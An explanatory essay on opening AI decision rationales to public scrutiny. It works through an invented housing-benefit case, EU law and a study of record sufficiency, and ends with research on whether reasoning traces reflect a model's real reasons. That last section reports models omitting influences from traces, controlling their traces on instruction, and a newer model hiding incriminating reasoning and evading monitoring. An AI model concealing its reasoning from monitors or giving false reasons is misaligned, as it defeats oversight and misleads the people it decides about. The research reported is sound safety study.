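# Public access to an AI system's reasons, and monitoring by the people it affects

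## What open access to an AI system's reasons means

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to decide things about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. Open access to an AI system's reasons means that the operator, the organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions, publishes the reasons for each decision. These reasons, called the decision rationale, are the facts the system relied on, the rule it applied and why the rule fits the facts. Anyone may read them without showing a personal interest or asking permission. The operator then relies on informal monitoring, in which people who have no official duty to inspect the reasons read what interests them and complain when something looks wrong.

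In a hypothetical city, an AI system decides 20,000 housing-benefit claims a year and refuses 4,000 of them. A refused claimant opens the record of her case and sees her household income listed as 2,900 euros a month, above the limit of 2,600. The total includes the wages of an adult son whom the population register still lists at her address, although he moved out in March. She can spot this mistake without training in law or statistics because she knows who lives with her.

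Her neighbour, who also has a grown-up son on the register, got the benefit last year. He can read refusals like hers, with the names removed, and ask why the city counted one son's wages and ignored the other's. A journalist with no stake in either claim can read all 4,000 refusals and the approvals as well. If 300 of the refusals contain the same mistake about a child who has left home, she may notice the repeated line about a registered adult and start ringing tenants' groups. The claimant can correct a fact about herself, but someone has to read strangers' records to find out that the city has a problem with its register.

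### Four things an operator can open

"The reasons" is a loose phrase. An operator could open at least four different things, and they expose different faults.

The general rules exist before any case is decided. They include the benefit policy, the income limits and, where the system uses a language model, the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. If the prompt tells the model to treat every registered adult as a resident, a tenants' lawyer can object before any refusal goes out. The philosophers Loi, Ferrario and Viganò have argued for this kind of openness, which they call "design publicity". According to Ganapini's summary in *Transparency as design publicity* (2021), they propose that the public should learn what goal an algorithm pursues, how its designers turned that goal into mathematics, and what tests and data they used to check its performance.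 The three philosophers doubt that explanations of single outcomes tell people much about whether a system is justified. Ganapini would still keep such explanations to help check what may have gone wrong, and the housing case supports her, because even flawless rules would not have shown that the son had moved out.

The decision record is the stored document that states one decision and its rationale. Working out what it must contain takes some effort, but the claimant has to be able to find the income figure and the mention of the son in it.

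A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. It may show something missing from the record, for instance that the model found a change-of-address form and disregarded it. How far the trace reflects what produced the answer is a separate and difficult question.

The log of actions lists which registers the system queried, which files it opened, and what it sent and when. It contains no justification, but a reader can check the justification against it. If the record cites a bank statement and the log shows that the system never opened one, somebody should ask why.

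Official guidance leans towards openness about the system as a whole. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, compared 16 guideline documents on AI in the public sector. They found calls for openness about a system's existence, purpose, data, accuracy and impact assessments, and for after-the-fact explanations of individual decisions. Publishing the reasons for every decision to everyone would go well beyond this.

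### A private explanation, a public record and an audit

The city could instead send each decision subject (the person the system decides about) a letter with the reasons for her own case. The claimant would learn from her letter about the mistake concerning her son, but not that 299 other households had received the same letter.

Publishing an explanation does not solve a further problem, which is that the institution giving it controls what goes into it and outsiders cannot check it. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) distinguishes a "logic of disclosure", in which an institution releases the documents themselves, from a "logic of communication", in which it withholds them and gives its own account of them. The paper's example closely resembles the invented city. The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to assess childcare benefits, and it disproportionately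 flagged people with a migration background. Officials told those who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and the authorities took thousands of children into foster care.

Under this distinction, a decision rationale is still communication, even when anyone can read it. Publishing all the rationales helps because readers can compare the 4,000 rationales with one another and with what they know of their own lives. But the comparison is much stronger when the rules and the log are open too.

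A formal auditor, as Loi and Spielkamp define the role, is entitled to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and some authority, perhaps a court, can punish a refusal. The journalist has no such right, so she has to guess from the outside at the population register's error rate, which an auditor could demand.

The auditor usually sees only a small share of the decisions. If he draws 200 of the city's 20,000 decisions at random, he should expect to find about three of the 300 faulty refusals, and those three files may look normal. Each of the 300 households, however, knows the fact that reveals the mistake.

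### Where the design comes from

The idea that outsiders should watch officials is old. The English jurist and philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in *On Publicity* that secrecy "is an instrument of conspiracy" and so should not be the system of a regular government. His constitutional writings, published in a modern edition as *Securities against Misrule* (1990), describe an informal "Public Opinion Tribunal" that publicity enables to monitor official conduct. According to *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), Bentham thought that trust and distrust of the authorities go together. The two are compatible because a claimant who can check the benefit office has more reason to trust it.

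McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, later distinguished two ways that legislators oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators themselves look for problems in the agencies. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let third parties watch the agencies and complain, and they step in when a complaint arrives. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress prefers fire alarm oversight.

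Ten years later, scholars still disagreed about whether any kind of oversight was enough. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, reported that some equated delegation to expert officials with abdication, because they expected the experts to mislead legislators, while others assumed that oversight would solve the problem.

Open access relies on people to raise an alarm when they notice a fault, while an audit is a patrol that looks for faults. Busuioc and colleagues warn that direct accountability to individual citizens may often be an illusion, and they expect journalists, lawyers, academics and campaign groups to raise most of the alarms on other people's behalf. But alarms only work for faults that somebody close to them can notice. An applicant can spot a wrong address, but no single applicant can spot a slight bias in how the system treats incomplete applications from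 two districts. A city that gave up audits would be relying on having few faults of the second kind.

*A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, by the political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2009), distinguishes transparency in process, which exposes the deliberations that lead to a decision, from transparency in rationale, which exposes the reasons for it. Mansbridge wanted less of the first from politicians, because they need room to negotiate and think tentatively, and more of the second. The distinction also bears on what to open in an AI system.

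In the city's case, the decision record belongs to rationale, while the trace and the log belong to process. Her argument for keeping process private applies only partly here, because it is about people, who stop changing their minds and stop asking questions that might look stupid when they have an audience. That is a fair reason to let the officials who choose the system's goals meet in private, but it doesn't justify hiding a list of the registers that a computer consulted.

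None of this yet amounts to accountability by the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency is not enough because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. In an earlier chapter, Bovens (2005) had allowed the forum to be as diffuse as the general public, but the later definition requires an explanation directed at somebody in particular.

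By that stricter test, publishing 20,000 decision records on a website does not hold anyone to account until a particular person or body asks about one and the city has to reply. Bovens counts a journalist as a possible forum, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a possible consequence. So the journalist meets the test, but the neighbour probably doesn't unless the city owes him an answer.

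Whether an organisation is obliged to publish also matters. Loi and Spielkamp distinguish information that an organisation merely makes accessible from transparency as a right, which entitles outsiders to the information. Without such a right, a city that publishes voluntarily can stop when a scandal breaks.

### Is more openness better?

Loi and Spielkamp collect four arguments for public transparency and acknowledge their weaknesses. The most familiar argument is that officials behave better when they expect public scrutiny. But the public may pay attention only to the few cases that reach the news, which leaves officials with a weak incentive in all the others.

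A second argument is that publication draws comments from experts and concerned citizens, which improves the technology. Loi and Spielkamp reply that a small group of selected experts may often be enough. That seems right for checking a model's code, but it is much less convincing for housing benefit, where the relevant expertise is knowing who lives in the flat.

According to the argument from informed choice, people need information to decide whether to use a system. This argument barely applies to the claimant, because she cannot take her claim to another city's system.

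The remaining argument is that citizens in a democracy are entitled to hold public authorities to account and to debate how those authorities use technology, whether or not any decision improves as a result. Evidence of poor results therefore cannot refute it. Loi and Spielkamp admit that some will find the principle unpersuasive if the public is uninterested in the debate or unable to follow it. Even if the argument obliges the city to publish, it does not ensure that anyone will catch the mistake about the son.

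de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, take the contrary view that full openness can do harm. Their concern is perceived legitimacy, that is, whether the public regards decisions as worthy of acceptance. They start from a television sketch in which an official types in a claimant's details, waits, and announces, "Computer says no." A bare decision is absurd, they observe, but turning the screen round to show the claimant an inscrutable algorithm would be more absurd still.

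They argue that full disclosure hides the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. It can also feed the suspicion that the real code is somewhere else, and it lets people see how muddled real decision-making is. They cite empirical work from 2012 and 2014 showing that greater transparency does not reliably produce trust and sometimes reduces it. They would give the public plain-language justifications and the name of whoever is responsible, and leave the code to auditors and researchers. Short justifications also suit the fire-alarm role, since people can react to an obvious wrong without watching continuously. They acknowledge that the analysis rests on many assumptions and guesses.

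This is an argument for publishing decision records and against publishing everything else, so it is only partly opposed to open access. It also concerns perceived legitimacy, which is a different goal from informal monitoring. If the city loses some public approval because of the journalist's story about the 300 refusals, its perceived legitimacy has fallen, but informal monitoring has worked as intended.

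The reverse case is more worrying, because well-written reasons could win acceptance for bad decisions. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht discuss this objection as "window-dressing": the published justification may not be the real one, and only access to the process could show whether it is. They reply with research on European Union lobbyists, who have to bring serious arguments even behind closed doors. That research is somewhat reassuring about lobbyists, who face people able to answer back, but hardly reassuring about software that can generate a presentable justification after the decision.

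### The chain that has to hold

Before informal monitoring can put one wrong refusal right, seven things must be true.

1. The city records the reasons.
2. The reasons are the ones that actually produced the decision.
3. The record is visible to people outside the benefit office.
4. Somebody reads it.
5. That reader understands it well enough to see the fault.
6. The reader reports the fault.
7. The city answers, and changes the decision if the complaint is sound.

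Busuioc and colleagues would attribute a failure in one of the later items on this list to weak accountability rather than a lack of transparency. They may be right by definition, but the claimant still doesn't receive her benefit in either case.

The chance of a correction is the product of the seven links' chances of holding, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links have held. If each link holds nine times in ten, the chance of a correction is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If only one faulty record in twenty is read and the other six links still hold nine times in ten, the chance falls to 2.7%, or about eight of the city's 300 faulty refusals.

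Eight complaints may still be enough, because the 300 cases share a cause, and a competent office that receives eight complaints about sons and daughters who have left home will look for the other 292. Other people's complaints won't lead the office to a one-off mistake. Having more readers also doesn't help when the second link fails in every case, because 300 records that all give the same plausible but false reason will look consistent to anyone who compares them.

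## Deciding what a published decision record must say

The first link in that chain is that the city records its reasons, which can be explanations or justifications. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives grounds for accepting it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) adopts this distinction from Tajouri and colleagues and finds a parallel in English administrative law, where Jennifer Cobbe separates an account of how an authority made a decision from an account of why.

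The explanation for the claimant's refusal is that the system looked up her address in the population register, found two adults, added their wages and compared the total with the income limit. All of that is accurate. The justification is that the benefit policy counts the income of every adult who lives in the home, and that the city assumes an adult registered at an address lives there. That assumption was wrong in her case, and it appears only in the justification.

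A justification alone is also inadequate. The claimant can't object to the city counting her son's wages if she doesn't know that it did, even though few people would dispute that households above the limit should go without the benefit. A decision rationale needs both an explanation and a justification. The explanation gives the facts the decision relied on, and the justification gives the rule and the reason it applies to those facts.

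### Why the city should write its reasons down at once

Suppose the claimant complains, and the benefit office replies that she also has too much money in savings. This may be true, but if the office can look for another ground after every complaint, it never has to defend the one it first gave.

US courts do not let a federal agency defend a decision with new reasons after the fact, though the agency may elaborate on the reason it originally gave. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), as Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". The Court restated the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), arguing that it promotes accountability and spares litigants and judges from having to respond to changing reasons. If the original explanation is too thin to review, the remedy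 under *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) is to obtain further explanation from the agency.

The EU's Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. An authority can therefore be right to refuse a claim and still be at fault for failing to give adequate reasons.

Timing matters even more when a language model can write a plausible justification months after the decision. Brandes accepts that a late record may be accurate, but its reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. One of his automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. The operator supplies the timestamp, so the check catches late records only if the operator reports the time honestly. Open access helps because once outsiders hold copies of May's records, the city can't quietly rewrite them in September.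 If the savings really matter, the city can make a new decision on that ground, and the claimant will know what she has to answer.

Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that many government systems produce outputs without recording the legal rules and data behind them, so staff have to review a case by hand when somebody challenges it. Andrews also describes a private-sector case from Connecticut. A mother in rented housing asked for her son to move in with her after an accident had left him unable to walk, talk or care for himself. An automated tenant-screening tool rejected him without giving a reason. The reason turned out to be a dropped shoplifting charge from before the accident. He spent a year longer than necessary in a nursing home. If the rejection had mentioned the charge, his mother could have contested it from the first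 day.

Andrews asks public bodies to record the events leading up to a decision, the data, the legal basis and the decision itself. Some reasons for a decision predate those events. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), whose idea of "reviewability" Brandes summarises, divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask which records each stage needs so that somebody can review it later. In the invented city, an official chose during commissioning to trust the population register. The claimant's record can't fully explain that choice, but it can name the resulting instruction so that a tenants' lawyer knows which document to ask for. Cobbe, Lee and Singh leave the format of such records to future guidance.

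### What EU law requires

The most detailed EU rule on the content of reasons concerns online platforms. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting provider that restricts a user's content or account must send that user a statement of reasons. In it, the provider must describe the restriction (including its territory and duration where relevant), the facts and circumstances it relied on, and any use of automated means. It must also name the legal or contractual ground, show why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to seek redress. The provider must therefore both explain and justify its decision.

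The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that this standard comes with no benchmark or guidance, which leaves platforms to decide how much detail they must give.

Housing benefit falls under a different law, the AI Act. Article 86 applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system significantly affects someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and the list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential public assistance benefits. The right does not apply where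 other EU law already provides it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

Article 86 provides much less than open access. Only the affected person can ask for an explanation, so a neighbour or journalist cannot use it. It also does not expressly require the operator to state the rule or show why it fits the facts.

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, though its starting date is hard to establish. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, the general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. They did not change Article 86, which is in another chapter. Another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments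 Enter Into Force*, confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their dates.

It probably helps very few people yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already in service before the new date for Chapter III, in December 2027, the Act applies to its operator only once the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Every benefit system now running was in service before then. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

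Recital 39 of the amending law, in the official text on EUR-Lex, ties the grace period to the date when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. A city that buys an unchanged system in 2028 would therefore benefit from the grace period if another city had been using the same model since 2026. On this reading of the Act, the dates are as follows.

| AI system | When a decision subject can rely on Article 86 |
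|---|---|
| New model, first in service on or after 2 December 2027 | From its first use |
| Older model with a significant design change on or after that date | From the change |
| Older, unchanged model that a public authority uses | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older, unchanged model that a private lender uses | No date |

A court might read the Act differently. Recital 40 justifies the delay by the lack of standards and authorities for the Chapter III obligations, and does not mention Article 86. A lawyer could argue that explaining to a claimant why she lost her benefit doesn't require a technical standard. But the AI Act gives cities little guidance on what to publish in 2026.

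### Ten questions and four uses

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things. The reader must be able to explain why the decision came out as it did, bound it (tell what others may and may not rely on it for), re-derive it by repeating the steps or see exactly why that is impossible, and challenge it. From these four uses, Brandes derives ten questions that a record must answer.

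| Question | Uses that need the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Who asserted what? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound |
| 3. On what material did the decision rest? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 6. What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | All four |
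| 7. What does the result not establish? | Bound |
| 8. What must stay true for the result to hold? | Bound, challenge |
| 9. Can a reader re-derive the decision, and which parts not? | Re-derive |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can somebody challenge it? | Challenge |

He argues for each question by asking whether a record that answered only the other nine would fail one of the four uses. Without the seventh answer, for example, a fraud department could treat the refusal of the claim as proof that the claimant lied about who lives with her, when the city had found only an entry in a register.

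The test supports each question only if one accepts the four uses, and it can't show that ten questions are enough. Brandes concedes that other lists are possible and that he wrote this one with his own earlier record format in mind. The list leaves at least one gap for informal monitoring. His reader has a single record, but the neighbour wants to know why the city treated two similar households differently. To let people compare records, the city would have to name its rules and their versions the same way in each one.

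On the second question, Brandes says that if nothing was unsettled, there was no real decision and an ordinary event log will do. A city could also misapply this by skipping the record for simple income refusals, which it regards as arithmetic. The 300 faulty refusals all look like arithmetic to the benefit office, but they were unsettled because the register might be wrong, which the office had not considered. The office should write the full record for every refusal, not only for those it finds difficult.

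### How existing records measure up

Brandes also tested how much of this a computer can check. He wrote three records about invented cases: a disputed label in a dataset, a photograph released for an advertising campaign, and a change to a clinical-trial registration. He then made 164 variants of these records, each with one defect. In 51 he deleted a required section, in 60 he emptied a field that answers one of the ten questions, in 23 he deleted a subject-specific field, and in 30 he broke a link between fields, for example by citing evidence that the record did not list.

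He ran four checks on each variant. Schema validation, which tests whether a file has the required structure, is the only one his existing format implements. It rejected all 51 variants with a missing section and accepted the other 113. The other three checks together caught those 113.

As Brandes stresses, these numbers are not detection rates, because he chose the mix of defects and designed the additional checks to find them. A more informative result came from a single file in which he blanked everything the format allowed. The record still passed schema validation with all 19 of its answer fields empty.

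Adding checks does not solve the problem, because no general check can distinguish a specific answer from a stock phrase. The five sample records distributed with Brandes's own format pass all four checks, yet they contain the same text on how to challenge a decision, whether the dispute is about a label or a piece of software. A record of a wrong decision can also pass. In another test record, a change was made before a clinical trial began, but the system applied the rule for changes made afterward. The record passed the checks, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed dates gets a different result. For this reason, Brandes does not require a sufficient record to describe a correct decision. The record must still be true, but nobody can establish that from the record alone.

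Brandes then looked at a format he had not designed, the schema of the Transparency Database, where the European Commission publishes platforms' statements of reasons. He judged that its 35 fields fully answer four of the ten questions: the material, the decider, the rule and the result. They partly answer two more, who asserted what and what the result does not establish. The schema has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it.

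The grades involve judgement. Brandes raised three of them during grading, and without those changes the count would have been two in full, three in part and five not at all. Article 17 requires the statement sent to the user to include the challenge route, so only the public copy lacks it. Leaving it out may be reasonable for a transparency database, but it is a poor choice for informal monitoring, because a stranger who spots a fault doesn't know where to report it.

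A decision record can have a field for the reason and still not distinguish one reason from another. Platforms must assign each decision to one of 17 categories, one of which is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues observe that anything that breaks a specific rule in a platform's terms also breaks the terms, so both labels are true and the schema has no rule for choosing between them. A city that listed "other failure to meet the conditions" among its refusal grounds would risk the same vagueness.

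Brandes then looked at what platforms write. He put the 396 platforms in the database's filter into a random order and took one statement from each until he had 25, nearly all from 2 November 2026. A language model graded them against the ten questions, and he checked its grades. All 25 statements showed who had decided and what the restriction was. But 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the schema has a field for that. Under a stricter reading, which Brandes adopted partway through the coding, the number was 24. Only two statements had free text that touched on any of the four questions that have no field in the schema, and none named a route for challenge.

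Some entries were worse than vague. One platform filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another copied the date of its decision into the field for the date of the content, because the system would not accept the upload otherwise. Brandes concludes that making a field compulsory ensures that platforms enter something, but not that they provide the required information.

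The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and no second person coded the statements. Its 25 statements are a tiny sample from a database that listed more than 4.7 billion. The figures of 18 and 24 depend heavily on what counts as a specific reason. The finding that the statements hardly ever contain answers to the four missing questions is somewhat firmer, because a simple keyword search almost always gave the same result as the language model for three of the four (all except whether anyone can re-derive the decision) and for the question of what a result does not establish.

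A larger gap is that Brandes ran no study with readers. Nobody has yet shown that people given a sufficient record explain, bound, re-derive or challenge decisions better than people given an ordinary one.

### One refusal, written twice

The claimant's refusal can at least show what the difference would look like. A thin record might read:

> Claim 4072, 12 May. The city refuses housing benefit. Ground: household income exceeds the limit. An automated system took this decision.

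This is not an empty record. It contains the outcome, the date, the ground and the use of automation, and it would compare quite well with many of the platforms' statements. A sufficient record of the same refusal, with invented details, follows the ten questions in order:

> 1. Claim: On 28 April the claimant applied for housing benefit and stated that she was the only adult in her home.
> 2. Point in doubt: The population register lists two adults at the address.
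> 3. Material: The system used the application form, the register entry as of 12 May, and wage data for April (claimant 1,950 euros, second adult 950 euros). It did not ask for a lease or other proof of residence.
> 4. Decider: Version 3.2 of the benefit system made the decision, and no official reviewed the case. The head of the housing-benefit office is responsible for the decision.
> 5. Rule: Section 4 of the benefit policy counts the income of every adult living in the home. Instruction 12 treats a registered adult as living there unless the file contains proof of a move. The file contained none. The total income is 2,900 euros, which exceeds the limit of 2,600 for every household.
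> 6. Result: This application is refused. The claimant may apply again at any time.
> 7. Not established: The decision does not establish that the second adult lives at the address or that the claimant gave false information.
> 8. Assumption: The register entry was correct on 12 May.
> 9. Repeating the decision: Anyone with the listed material can repeat the calculation. The language model's reading of the scanned form may vary, so the file includes the text it extracted.
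> 10. Challenge: The claimant may object to the benefit office within six weeks, for example by submitting her son's new lease. Anyone may report a fault in Instruction 12 to the same office.

From the thin record, the claimant learns only that the city thinks her income is too high. She earns 1,950 euros, so she can tell something is wrong, but she has to guess whether the office mistyped her wages, counted a one-off payment or confused her with somebody else. From the second record, she learns that the problem involves her son, and what to send and where.

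Someone who has never met the claimant can repeat the calculation and get 2,900 euros again, so the arithmetic is correct. Without the second adult, the total is 1,950 euros, well under the limit, so the refusal depends entirely on one register entry, which she disputed in her application. No reader could work that out from the words "household income exceeds the limit".

The neighbour can check whether his own approval relied on Instruction 12 or on an earlier version. A tenants' lawyer can challenge the instruction itself, arguing that it makes claimants prove that somebody has left even though nobody first asks them for the proof.

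The journalist gains the most from sufficient records. In thin records, the 300 faulty refusals look the same as every other refusal on grounds of income. With sufficient records, she can search for cases in which the form and the register disagree about the number of adults and the system followed the register. She still won't know which sons and daughters have really left, but she will have a list of households to ask about.

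Writing ten answers for each of 20,000 decisions may cost less than it sounds, because much of the text can come from the system's own log and rulebook, and some of it, such as the office's address, should be the same every time. But the rest could become standard text too, as it did in Brandes's own samples. The point in doubt, the material, the application of the rule and the conditions on which the result depends have to come from the individual case, because those details let a reader see the mistake about the son.

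## Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones

The longer version of the claimant's record lists a register entry, an instruction and a sum. She can check whether each is correct, but she can't check the record's fidelity, which is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the system's decision to refuse her claim.

For part of her claim, the stated reason is easy to check. If an ordinary computer program adds 1,950 and 950 and compares the total with 2,600, anybody who can read the program can see that this comparison decided the result. But a language model read her application and judged that the file contained no proof of her son's move. Perhaps it looked for a lease, as Instruction 12 requires, and found none. Or perhaps her clumsy grammar swayed the judgement, and the model wrote "no proof" because refusals usually contain that phrase. The record would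 be the same in both cases, and so would the log, which lists the files the system opened but not how it interpreted them.

### How a model writes a reasoning trace

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose the next token, it passes all the text so far through many layers of arithmetic. It then adds the token to the text and starts again. A reasoning model writes its trace this way before it answers. In *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, Chivers (2026) describes the trace as a "scratchpad" in which the model writes down ideas in English to keep track of them.

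The model processes its own notes at every step, so they can affect its answer. If it has written "second adult registered, no lease", the refusal may depend on those words. The notes therefore have some value as evidence of the model's reasons that a later explanation lacks.

The computation behind each token isn't written out, so a model can arrive at a refusal there and then write steps that lead to it. It can also use a fact without mentioning it, because nothing requires the written steps to include everything that influenced the answer. And it learned to write from human texts, in which people often give the respectable reason for what they did rather than the real one.

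A model needs its written reasoning most when the task is hard. Similarly, few people can multiply two six-digit numbers without paper, so anyone watching them work sees most of the calculation. But a simple benefit claim may only require adding two wages and looking for a lease, which a 2026 model could do without writing anything. The written reasoning then constrains the answer very little, and many of the decisions a city would automate are this simple.

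### The trace, a summary or a later rationale

The city could publish the raw trace of the claimant's case. In an invented example, the form lists one adult and the register lists two. The trace includes this mismatch and the observation that people often forget to update the register. The model then finds no lease and counts the son because of Instruction 12.

It could instead publish a summary, for example that the register lists two adults and the file contains no proof of a move. This is shorter and accurate, but it leaves out the remark about people forgetting to update the register, which is the part of the trace the journalist would have wanted most.

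Or the city could have a model write a rationale after the decision is made. This is the easiest way to get answers to all ten of Brandes's questions in a consistent format. But because the model is given the outcome it has to defend, it can easily produce a good argument for a bad decision.

| Published text | Could it have affected the decision? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Yes | It may omit the real cause, and it is long and untidy |
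| Summary of the trace | No | It has all the gaps of the trace and may add more |
| Rationale written afterwards | No | Its writer already knows the outcome |

The city can avoid some of this by changing the order of the work. The model first fills in a short form, recording "yes" for a second registered adult, "no" for proof of a move, and wages of 1,950 and 950. An ordinary program then applies Instruction 12 and the income limit to those entries only, so the stated facts determine the outcome. The model's reason for entering "no" for proof of a move remains uncertain, but checking one entry is a much smaller task than checking a whole decision. The method won't work for a rule that calls for an overall judgement, such as an exception for "particular hardship", because the model's weighing of the facts is then the decision itself.

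### What the experiments found

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested traces by giving models questions with hints about the answer. Because the researchers had planted the hints, they knew one possible influence on each answer and could look for it in the trace. NDTV reported that Claude mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

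Those models are now old, and the hints were artificial, but the figures show that a trace can be fluent and relevant and still leave out something that influenced the answer. They do not mean that three-quarters of a benefit system's reasons are false. In the city, the equivalent of a hint might be an official's note in the file that reads "second application this year".

Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, nevertheless saw traces as an opportunity for AI safety, though they called reading them an imperfect method that might not last. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can detect particular features of a model's behaviour, such as an intention to cause harm. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* went further and claimed that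 monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

This is compatible with Anthropic's result. A safety team watching for misconduct can do well even if the misconduct shows up in a model's trace only occasionally over thousands of steps. The claimant needs the reason for her one refusal, so a trace that is good for detecting misconduct can still be a poor statement of reasons.

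#### Can models change their traces on request?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a test of whether models can deliberately alter their traces. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from established benchmarks and adding an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score was the share of traces in which the model followed the instruction.

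The 13 models did badly, scoring from 0.1% to 15.4%. They included several OpenAI and Claude models and some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote that it had already used the word and then used it four more times. The same article gives a score of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well above OpenAI's maximum. The difference may be because OpenAI's maximum refers to "current" frontier models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old by then.

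In the same study, larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely.) Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

OpenAI took the low scores as good news for safety, with the caveat that following instructions about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for hiding a bad intention. The result was less useful to the claimant, because a model that can't rewrite its trace on request can still leave things out of it, as the hint test had shown.

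#### The accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI announced in a post shared by its president, Brockman (2026), that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT [chain of thought] grading" affecting released models. During reinforcement learning, other language models grade a model's attempts. Some of these graders had access to the model's chain-of-thought traces as well as its answers, so training could have rewarded traces for looking good.

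In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an outside group of AI-safety researchers, examined OpenAI's analysis of how accidentally grading its models' reasoning traces during training had affected them. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the traces in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

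OpenAI argued that little harm had resulted. Graders gave very similar scores whether or not they saw the traces, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern was that grading could suppress rare statements while barely changing the average scores. If a model reveals a troubling aim in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those, the model may learn to stop mentioning the aim. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%. Ruling it out would require figures on the scale of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer concluded that the published evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who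 assumed the company had reported selectively.

A city that buys such a model can check less than Redwood Research could, because Redwood saw a draft and got OpenAI to answer its most important questions. The city has to take the supplier's word for why the traces look the way they do.

#### The decline in autumn 2026

The reassuring results from March did not hold for GPT-6 Astra, the new flagship model OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's traces were harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its traces and was less likely to include incriminating information in them.

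Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports how often models altered their traces as instructed, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. These rates are comparable with one another, but comparing them with the March scores is riskier because a model's control over its trace depends on the trace's length.

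The worst results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, which no benefit office would do. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is reassuring about complicated plots, but less so for a city whose typical task is adding two wages, because that task needs little reasoning.

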